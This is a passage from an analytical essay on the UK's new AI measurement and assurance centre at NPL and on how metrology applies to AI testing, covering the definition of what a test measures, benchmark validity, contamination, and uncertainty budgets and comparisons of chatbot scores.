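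The second panel, on priorities for the assurance sector, had speakers from an assurance company, a consultancy, a think tank and techUK. None of the listed speakers came from a leading AI developer, a sector regulator or an organisation that mainly uses AI rather than develops it, such as a hospital or a bank, though people from such organisations may well have been in the audience. But the Centre will need developers' cooperation if it is going to work on highly capable AI systems, and its methods will be of little use unless buyers want the results.

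### Leadership and a new government

Hoffmann runs the Centre while also serving as head of NPL's data science and AI department and head of strategic growth. This suggests that the Centre is more a programme within the existing laboratory than a separate institution, which should save on overheads. She was previously head of digital standards at DSIT, where she oversaw the UK's AI Standards Hub partnership. Chris Barnes, a professor at University College London, is NPL's head of science for AI.

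After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, the UK government split DSIT's responsibilities among the Cabinet Office, the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and the culture department. Catherine Page, the official who spoke at the launch, is a BIST deputy director who leads on policy for AI adoption and the growth of the AI sector. BIST also funds the National Measurement System, so it appears to be the Centre's new sponsor, although the public contract notices still name DSIT.

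Narayan, the AI minister who praised the Centre in January, is no longer in the department that appears to pay for it. He kept the AI brief but now works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. The move need not disrupt a signed four-year contract, but it could make a renewal harder if neither department sees the Centre as its own project.

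Parliamentary scrutiny is also moving between committees. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reports that a business committee will take the lead on BIST and its associated bodies, while the science committee's official remit shrinks to the Government Office for Science. As a result, the MPs most interested in measurement may have little formal responsibility for it.

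The new government has so far put its money elsewhere. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four investments under AI security, and the Centre is not among them. It announces an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, over 11 times the value of the Centre's whole contract. Part of the institute's job is to develop technical standards, which brings its work closer to NPL's.

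A week after the launch, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute should anchor the UK's assurance industry and that no other public body is better placed to do so. Their best evidence is Inspect, the institute's free software for evaluating AI models, which several other countries' institutes already use. NPL has nothing comparable for AI. But they concede that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate and that the institute must avoid overstretching its technical staff. NPL already has a contract to support assurance firms, so it would be simpler to let the Centre do that work and build on Inspect where it can.

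### What is public so far

The Centre's aims, the summary of the October 2025 meeting, the questions in the call for evidence and the launch programme are public. NPL does not appear to have published a work plan with dates, a list of companies it has helped, or any research under the Centre's name. The life cycle and the meeting report came out before the contract started.

NPL may still be on schedule. It must deliver at least three research outputs to the government each year, and the first year runs until the end of March 2027. Careful experiments also take longer than eight months to plan, run and write up.

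Judging by the title of Duncan's talk, NPL already uses some protocols. It could publish them as drafts so that other laboratories could try them and check whether they get the same results.

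## What exactly is measured when an AI system is tested?

Another laboratory can check a result from one of NPL's protocols only if both laboratories agree on what they are measuring. This is rarely a problem with length. A table's length doesn't depend on anyone measuring it, so two people with different rulers can compare results. But someone has to decide what "reasoning", "safety" or "fairness" covers before an AI system can be scored on it.

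Most AI tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts them with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure abstract concepts only indirectly. A greengrocer weighing apples can define what is being measured in one sentence, by saying whether the bag counts. For safety, writing that definition may take most of the effort.

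### From an idea to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can put on a scale. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of problem and adapt a four-level framework from social science. Here is how it would apply to the claim "this chatbot gives safe medical advice":

1. The background concept is everything people mean by the word. A patient may take "safe" to mean that the chatbot never misses a heart attack, while a hospital manager may also want it not to fill the emergency department with healthy people. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, defines safety as a system's ability not to cause harm to life, property or the environment. That is sensible, but nobody could mark a chatbot's answers with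 it.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to something observable. For example, an answer is unsafe if a person who followed it would probably delay urgent care or take a harmful dose of a drug. Evaluators also decide here how the observations combine, such as by counting unsafe answers.
3. The measurement instruments are the practical means of applying the definition, such as instructions for the doctors who mark the answers and a rule for what happens when they disagree.
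4. The measurements are the scores that come out, such as 94 safe answers out of 100. To get them, evaluators also need a sample of questions, and they have to say which population of questions it represents.

Wallach and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only broad definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, and could disagree about whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

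Skipping the definition also makes it harder for people who don't code to challenge a test. A nurse can dispute what counts as harmful advice but probably can't critique a scoring script. In one of Wallach and colleagues' examples, people with disabilities notice that a test for demeaning text leaves out calling them "inspirational", which a programmer might never have thought to include.

After all this, evaluators still have to check construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence:

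| Kind of validity | What one might ask about the chatbot test |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the questions and the marking look sensible to doctors and patients? |
| Content | Do the questions cover the main ways in which advice can do harm, including to children and pregnant women? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with those from a validated test of the same thing? |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from scores for something else, such as politeness? |
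| Hypothesis | Do they fit what doctors already know, such as that vague descriptions of symptoms lead to worse advice? |
| Predictive | Do they predict anything outside the test, such as how many users reach hospital too late? |
| Consequential | What happens once people rely on the score? If only missed emergencies lose marks, developers may build chatbots that send everyone to hospital. |

### Two definitions, two winners

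Researchers already assess the safety of chatbots' medical advice in different ways. Yu, Huang and colleagues put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots (*Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, 2026). Five clinical raters then judged how safe the answers were, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Xiao, Liao and colleagues compared chatbots on triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They also point out that a plausible answer can still do harm if it misses a warning sign.

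The choice can decide which product ranks higher. In an invented example, an evaluator puts 100 questions to chatbots A and B, of which 20 describe emergencies and 80 describe minor problems.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful answers to the other 80 questions | 8 | 1 |
| Definition 1: share of all answers that are harmless | 91% | 95% |
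| Definition 2: share of emergencies sent for urgent care | 95% | 80% |

B is safer under the first definition and A under the second. Both definitions are reasonable, and the doctors marked the same answers in the same way, so more careful marking would not settle which is safer.

The evaluator could try to combine the two kinds of error by counting a missed emergency *w* times as much as any other harmful answer. A's total harm is then *w* + 8 and B's is 4*w* + 1, so A is safer whenever *w* is greater than 7/3, or about 2.3. Most doctors would probably set *w* much higher than that, since a missed stroke is far worse than bad advice about a rash, but choosing *w* is a judgement about medicine and about what people value.

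The result also depends on the mix of questions. If half of them had described emergencies and the error rates had stayed the same, A would have scored higher under both definitions, with 92.5% of its answers harmless compared with 89.4% of B's. A usable measurand for this chatbot therefore has to specify the kinds of question as well as the meaning of "safe".

Reversals like this happen with real models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three language models ten medical scenarios, 60 times each. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming a relevant condition (99.2%) but the worst at choosing what the patient should do (48.8%). GPT-4o scored 94.7% and 64.7% on the same tasks. Which model gives better medical advice therefore depends on whether the test measures identifying the condition or choosing what to do about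 it.

### Do current benchmarks measure what they are meant to?

Andrew Bean, who led that study, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of how benchmark designers handle these problems. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445.

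For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. Reviewers examined 46 of the papers twice. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages below are approximate.

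About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so roughly 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Questions were often chosen for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% did so in part. This matters because a reused school exam that bans calculators, for example, will contain numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles harder numbers.

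The reviewers made eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon.
- Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
- Choose representative tasks.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for test questions leaking into training data.
- Compare models statistically.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid.

A metrologist would recognise the first three as defining the measurand.

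*The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in concluding from this evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't include a justification. When Bean and colleagues worked through GSM8K as an example, they judged it generally valid for school mathematics but were more doubtful about using it to measure "logical reasoning".

A newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), tests the benchmarks themselves. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because their rankings were unusable. They reasoned that two benchmarks for the same property should rank the models similarly, and benchmarks for different properties should not.

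Safety benchmarks often failed the first part. Different benchmarks for bias, or for whether a model refuses harmful requests, frequently produced rankings with little or no correlation, and some rankings were negatively correlated. Capability benchmarks failed the second part, because rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests.

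One widely used bias test, BBQ, may mostly measure reasoning. It includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that is merely bad at logic. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

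The format of the test also mattered. A shared format, such as free-text answers marked by another AI model, predicted similar rankings between two tests better than a shared subject did.

These results do not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because safety may have many parts that don't correlate with each other, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning and knowledge may overlap because larger models do better at almost everything, just as height and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tries to remove the effect of size with a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. This statistical model predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than an existing method based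 on scaling laws, so reasoning and knowledge may be separable.

NPL can apply this lesson easily because Desai and colleagues have released their data. Anyone with a new test can run it on some of the same models and see whether it merely reproduces the ranking from a test of something else.

### When the answers are in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or something close to them. A contaminated score is like the mark of a student who saw the exam paper in advance.

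The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix faults in real open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. All three could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

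Engineers also re-examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the benchmark. Some tests accepted only programs containing a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. A capable model would fail these tests unless it had seen the original fix, so the faulty tests increased the effect of contamination on scores.

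OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long stretches of text that match the test. This requires access to the data, which an outside laboratory usually lacks, and it misses paraphrases. *LastingBench* (2025) describes an alternative called PaCoST, in which researchers rewrite each question and check whether the model is significantly more confident on the original.

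*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect memorised text using only a model's output. The model is asked to continue a document from the test set, one word or word fragment at a time, first without and then with related documents placed in front. The related documents usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to worsen them on memorised text. In one patent from a model's training data, they corrected two predictions and spoiled eleven, while in a patent the model had never seen, they corrected ten and spoiled one.

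Across 11 models with known training data, the method scored a dataset used in training as more contaminated than an unused one about 95% of the time. But the unused datasets were all newer than the models, so the method may partly be detecting the age of the text. Lau and colleagues describe their results for commercial models as mainly exploratory.

Paraphrases of test problems may be the bigger problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data published by the developers of the AI model Olmo 3. They found reworded equivalents for 76% of the problems in one programming test and all of those in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

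They then trained models on reworded questions at about the rate they had found in real data. Scores on other questions from the same reasoning test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In further experiments with heavier exposure to reworded questions, the gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, which suggests that the models had improved at that benchmark rather than at reasoning in general. The comparison tests were imperfect, though, and Olmo 3 scored close to chance on one of them before this training.

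Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence, but it blocks only one route out of the five that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify. For medical questions, the routes would look like this:

- Direct: the questions themselves are in the training data.
- Derivative: the training data contain the published case reports from which doctors wrote the questions.
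- Temporal: the test asks for a prediction, but the outcome became public before training ended.
- Distributional: the questions are new but follow such a familiar pattern that a model can answer them without the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the system finds the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web.

Keeping test questions secret stops an AI system from training on them directly, but it can still learn from related material. Whether that is a problem depends on the measurand, the quantity the test is meant to measure. A chatbot that has absorbed thousands of case reports has learned medicine much as a student doctor does, and patients would welcome that. But if the test is meant to show that the chatbot can work out an unfamiliar diagnosis, the same reports spoil the result.

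### Testing a model and testing a system

Angulo and colleagues point out that a test score depends not only on the model but also on the testing software, the effort spent getting good answers out of the model, the choice of questions and any contamination. A chatbot in use involves still more parts, including search tools, safety filters and the person typing.

The framework for UK public bodies uses "evaluation" for the AI model and "testing" for the whole system around it, including data flows and user interfaces. The government's general guidance uses "evaluation" differently, to mean judging risks and effects. Measuring whole systems is one of the principles Hoffmann set out for NPL, and the medical study is good evidence for it.

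Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the three models alone and also recruited 1,298 people in the UK, giving each of them medical scenarios to deal with as if at home. Some could consult one of the models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

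In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

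Cheaper tests without human users would not have predicted this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions matched to scenarios in which their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

All three models are now old, and the participants were only acting out an illness. A current chatbot might ask better questions and close much of the gap. But finding out would take another trial with people, which is slow and expensive.

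The same gap can appear with professional users. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. A test report on such a tool should therefore specify whether the measurand is the tool's accuracy or that of the radiologist using it.

### Are these properties quantities at all?

A sceptic could object that safety and fairness aren't quantities, so putting numbers on them gives a false impression of precision. Metrologists can partly answer this because they already deal with properties that are harder to quantify than length.

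The *International vocabulary of metrology*, the field's agreed dictionary, distinguishes quantities with units, ordinal quantities and nominal properties. Length has a unit, so it makes sense to say that one table is twice as long as another. An ordinal quantity, such as pain on a scale from zero to five, has an order but no unit. A patient whose pain falls from four to two feels better, but the pain has not necessarily halved. A nominal property, such as the colour of a paint sample, has no magnitude. For AI, the type of mistake in a chatbot's answer would be nominal, since categories such as "wrong dose" and "invented symptom" have no magnitude.

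Under the vocabulary's third edition, people can "examine" a nominal property but not measure it. Metrologists disagree about whether they need the separate word, according to *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025). The JCGM (2023), the international committee responsible for the vocabulary, gave nominal properties their own chapter in a draft of the fourth edition. It also noted a continuing controversy over whether order alone makes a property quantitative. One commenter proposed widening the definition of "quantity" so that nominal properties would count as measurable, but the JCGM refused because this "contradicts a century-long tradition".

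Most of this matters less for AI than it may seem, because many test results are simple counts, such as 91 harmless answers out of 100. The mistake is to treat such a count as an amount of safety and conclude that a chatbot scoring 90% is twice as safe as one scoring 45%. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests the more modest claim that one system is at least as capable as another on a given set of tasks. Some researchers defend stronger scales based on the odds of a correct answer. Others reply that any renumbering of a hidden ability is equally valid if it keeps the order, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) recounts.

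An average of grades depends on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose doctors grade the harm in each answer as none (0), mild (1) or severe (2). Chatbot C gives two mildly harmful answers, while chatbot D gives one harmless answer and one severely harmful one. Both average 1. If "severe" counts as 5 instead, D averages 2.5 and looks much worse. If it counts as 1.5, D averages 0.75 and looks better. All three numberings put the grades in the same order, so the order alone can't establish which chatbot is safer. Reporting how many answers fell into each grade would be more honest.

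Hardness is probably metrology's most useful precedent for testing AI. In a Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of metal under fixed loads and records how deep it goes. The *OrdinalQuantity* entry on onto-wiki.eu reproduces the vocabulary's description of an ordinal quantity as one "defined by a conventional measurement procedure" and gives Rockwell C hardness as an example. People who buy steel rely on the result without needing to know a "true" hardness apart from the procedure. NPL could likewise define an AI system's urgent-care score, for example, as whatever a particular protocol produces.

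This lets laboratories agree, but it doesn't make the test a good one. Someone could define medical safety as the share of answers containing the words "see a doctor". Every laboratory would get the same result, and a chatbot that said nothing else would score 100%. Hardness is worth measuring because it gives engineers some indication of a material's strength and resistance to wear. An urgent-care score would need similar evidence that people who use high-scoring chatbots get to hospital in time.

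## How certain is a test result?

Suppose a laboratory has decided exactly what counts as a correct medical answer, and a chatbot gets 80% of 500 questions right. The laboratory still needs to know how far that 80% could be from the value it set out to measure. Metrologists work this out with an uncertainty budget, a list of everything that could have shifted the result and by how much. The ±5 g uncertainty in the weight of the greengrocer's apples came from a budget with three entries.

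### The international guide

The rules for these budgets are in the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, which metrologists call the GUM. Its core document is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of a 1995 text. Work on it began in 1977, when laboratories in different countries had no agreed way of stating uncertainty. Of the 32 laboratories that received a questionnaire, 21 replied. Almost all of those wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed about what it should be.

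The procedure they eventually got comes down to five steps:

1. Write down how the result *y* depends on every input that matters, as an equation *y* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …).
2. Estimate each input and its standard uncertainty *u*, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. "Type A" estimates come from statistics on repeated observations, such as the greengrocer's repeated weighings. "Type B" estimates come from anything else, such as a calibration certificate or experience with the instrument.
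3. Check whether any inputs are correlated, so that their errors tend to go in the same direction.
4. Combine the independent uncertainties as the root of the sum of their squares: *u*c = √[(*c*₁*u*₁)² + (*c*₂*u*₂)² + …]. Each *c* is the amount by which the result changes when that input changes by one unit.
5. Multiply by a coverage factor *k* to get the expanded uncertainty, *U* = *k* × *u*c. With *k* = 2, the range *y* ± *U* should contain the true value about 95% of the time, as long as the errors roughly follow a bell curve and there are enough data.

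The third step is easy to skip. In the guide's example, an engineer calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference resistor, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. Any error in the reference shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the total is uncertain by 10 × 0.1, or 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give √10 × 0.1, or 0.32 ohms. Errors on ten test questions about the same patient can be linked in the same way.

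OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an updated introduction to the GUM, was written mainly for physical quantities but doesn't exclude software. It describes measurement as an experimental or computational process and allows the thing measured to be virtual. That description also includes comparison with a measurement standard, so AI testers can use the arithmetic but can't claim traceability.

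### A budget for a chatbot's score

Here is a budget for the chatbot, with invented figures. The 500 questions cover 100 patient cases, with five questions on each.

The laboratory treats these 500 questions as a sample of all the similar questions it could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the simple standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points.

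But the questions aren't independent, because a chatbot that misunderstands a case will probably get several questions about it wrong. Suppose the correlation between answers on the same case is 0.3. The variance (the square of the standard error) then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2, and the standard error grows to 2.7 points. The 500 questions are only as informative as about 227 independent ones.

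The laboratory also allows 2 points for the wording of the prompt and 1 point for errors in grading. Each adds directly to the score, so every *c* in the formula is 1.

| Source | How the laboratory could estimate it | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions, and chance in the replies | Scatter of scores between cases | 2.7 | 58% |
| Prompt wording | Repeat the test with other wordings | 2.0 | 33% |
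| Grading | Have doctors re-mark some answers | 1.0 | 8% |
| Combined | Root of the sum of squares | 3.5 | |
| Expanded, *k* = 2 | Twice the combined figure | 7 | |

The result is 80% ± 7 points, so the true value is probably between 73% and 87%. The simple standard error alone would have given about ±3.6 points.

The budget also helps in deciding how to improve the test. Doubling the number of cases would reduce ±7 to ±5.8, and even unlimited cases would leave ±4.5, because wording and grading errors don't shrink as cases are added. Dividing the original 100 cases at random among four wordings would give ±6.0 without requiring any more answers, if each wording shifts the score independently, because the shifts would partly cancel.

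Alternatively, the laboratory could fix one wording in its protocol and remove variation in wording from the uncertainty budget. This is legitimate because the quantity being measured becomes the score with that wording. Metrologists do the same when they specify the temperature at which they measure a steel bar. A fixed wording makes results easier to compare, but the score is less informative about performance with patients, who will phrase their questions however they like.

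### How large are these effects in real tests?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual starting point for error bars on AI benchmarks. Miller, who works at Anthropic, objected to the industry's habit of putting the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. His paper introduced the idea of treating questions as a sample from a larger population, at least in the form that AI evaluators now use.

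Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on three real benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. Allowing for the groups made its standard error 3.05 times as large, so the 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. The factor of 1.48 in the chatbot example is therefore fairly typical.

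**Run-to-run variation** arises because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This limits repeatability. When the laboratory asks each question once, the simple standard error already includes this variation, so giving it a separate line in the chatbot's uncertainty budget would count it twice.

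In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, so two-thirds of the variance comes from chance in the answers and one-third from the choice of questions. Asking every question twice and averaging cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition cannot cut it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls it. At zero temperature, a true-or-false question that the model used to get right 60% of the time is always answered correctly, and one that it got right 40% of the time is always answered wrongly. Every run then gives the same score, but in Miller's example the variance due to the choice of questions triples. The average score can change too. A laboratory that gets exactly 80% on every rerun still doesn't know how the chatbot would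 do on 500 other questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance document AI 800-3, makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's statisticians analysed results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both findings are correct because they concern different quantities.

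They also separated variation in answers to the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on both of two tasks, reading simple tables of data and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from one question to another. This difference could matter to a hospital as much as the average score. If a chatbot always fails on the same kinds of question, staff can learn not to use it for those, but unpredictable mistakes are much harder to guard against.

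The effect of **prompt wording** can't be looked up in a handbook, unlike the expansion of steel with temperature. The 2 points in the budget are an assumption, and the real figure depends on the model and the task. Wording can clearly matter in individual cases, such as the two similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage that got opposite advice. But large effects on individual answers can cancel out in an average, so a laboratory has to measure the effect on the score itself. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly through different interfaces, with and without web search, and used a statistical model to separate the effects. A laboratory could include wording as a factor in the same kind of design.

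**Grading** was simple when benchmarks were multiple-choice. For free-text answers, evaluators increasingly use another AI model as the grader, and its errors may be mostly in one direction. Suppose an AI grader accepts 84% of the chatbot's 500 answers. Doctors re-mark a random 100 and find that it wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected one, so its score is about 4 points too high. Under the GUM, a laboratory should correct a known error rather than just widen the uncertainty to cover it, so it reports 80%.

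The correction is itself uncertain by about 2.2 points, because the doctors checked only a fifth of the answers. They would have to re-mark about 270 answers to reduce that to the 1 point in the budget. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that uses human marks to correct AI graders and requires at least 15 marks. That minimum is very low, since re-marking only 15 answers would leave the correction for this grader uncertain by about 6 points. Doctors also disagree among themselves, so a complete budget would need an entry for that.

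### Is a rival that scores 84% better?

Suppose another laboratory, using its own questions, wording and graders, gives a second chatbot a score of 84%. The standard uncertainty of that score would be about 3.3 points, and the difference between the two chatbots' scores would have a standard uncertainty of √(3.5² + 3.3²), or 4.8 points. At *k* = 2, the second chatbot's lead is 4 ± 9.6 points, so a buyer can't tell which is better.

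One laboratory can do much better by giving both chatbots the same 500 questions. Most questions will be easy for both or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. Suppose the rival alone is right on 25 questions and the first chatbot alone is right on 5:

- The lead is (25 − 5)/500, which is still 4 points.
- Its simple standard error is √[(30/500 − 0.04²)/500], or 1.1 points. If the differences are as strongly correlated within cases as the scores were, this grows to 1.6.
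- Both chatbots got the same wording and the same grader, so most of those errors cancel. The laboratory allows 1 point in case the wording or the grader happened to favour one of them.
- The combined uncertainty is √(1.6² + 1²), or 1.9 points, and the lead is 4 ± 3.8 points.

The rival is probably better, but the difference is only just outside the margin of error. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). When both models tend to get the same questions wrong, the covariance is large, which lowers the variance of the difference. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it only requires testing both models on the same questions.

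If the chatbots had disagreed on 100 questions, with the rival right on 60 of them, the lead would still be 4 points but the margin would be ±6.2, and the laboratory would need more questions to settle the matter. Miller gives a formula for calculating in advance how many are needed. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting 1.5 points would take nearly 3,900. Many benchmarks are far too small to support the one-point leads that companies announce.

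*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the simpler rule of declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious but can miss real differences. For two independent, equally uncertain scores, it requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference would. It also makes no use of shared questions. The two chatbots' intervals, roughly 73–87% and 77–91%, overlap heavily even though the paired comparison favours the rival. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives the better advice of reporting an interval for the difference itself.

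### When there are few results

Miller's formulas work best with many questions, but Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that evaluators will often have too few. They work at the AI Security Institute, which tests AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so an evaluation may produce fewer than 20 results.

Their method uses a hierarchical Bayesian statistical model. It is hierarchical because it accounts for how results are nested, with repeated attempts grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain. It is Bayesian because the evaluator starts with a stated range of plausible scores, called a prior, and updates it with the data to get a probability for every possible score.

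Because of the hierarchy, results on one topic affect the estimates for the others. If a chatbot gets 9 out of 10 questions right on skin conditions but about 70% on every other topic, the estimate for skin conditions will be somewhere between 70% and 90%, because ten questions are weak evidence that it is better at that topic. This usually makes estimates more accurate, but it could also hide a dangerously low score on children's medicine by pulling the estimate up towards the average.

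A probability for every score helps with safety thresholds. Suppose a developer promises extra precautions once a model passes 25% on some dangerous task. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are practically the same result, but only the higher one would trigger the precautions. It is more useful to report, for example, a 60% chance that the model is above the threshold than to report either score alone.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It scored 47% on coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% on reasoning (83–85%). The test had 6,768 reasoning questions and only 1,257 coding questions, so the plain average across all questions is about 78%. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is roughly midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues regard the plain average as an overestimate, but whether it is one depends on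 what "overall" means. If users asked five reasoning questions for every coding question, 78% would be about right. The evaluator has to decide what to measure before either method can give a correct answer.

One of the paper's rules seems wrong. It treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose a short test gives model A an interval of 60% to 90%, and a long test gives model B an interval of 79% to 81%. B's interval is inside A's, but A could be 15 points worse. Short tests produce wide intervals, so under this rule a short test would make almost any two models look equivalent.

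NIST recommends considering a similar type of hierarchical model, the generalized linear mixed model. Its statisticians found that this model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. The model also estimates how difficult each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty ratings. Such estimates can help evaluators find faulty questions.

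For a test with hundreds of independent questions, Miller's formulas are probably enough, and far more people can check them. The hierarchical methods are most worthwhile when data are scarce or unevenly spread across topics.

### Uncertainty about one patient

The uncertainty discussed so far is about a score, which describes a system's performance over many cases. A doctor looking at one X-ray needs to know how likely the tool is to be right about that patient. Even if a laboratory knew that the tool was right on exactly 90% of images, the tool's answer could be almost certain to be right for one patient and little better than a guess for the next.

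Much of NPL's research is on this second kind of uncertainty. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) emphasise it in their review of the laboratory's work on trustworthy AI. NPL also contributed to the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), which is for AI that interprets signals from the light sensors in smartwatches and hospital monitors. These sensors track the pulse of blood through the skin, and AI models use the signal to estimate blood pressure or detect an irregular heartbeat.

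Suppose a doctor treats patients whose systolic blood pressure is above 140, and a watch estimates 146. From that number alone, the doctor can conclude only that the patient is more likely than not to be above the limit. If the watch also reports an uncertainty of ±4 at *k* = 2, the probability that the patient is above the limit is over 99%. If the uncertainty is ±10, the probability is about 88%, and the doctor might take another reading with a cuff before prescribing.

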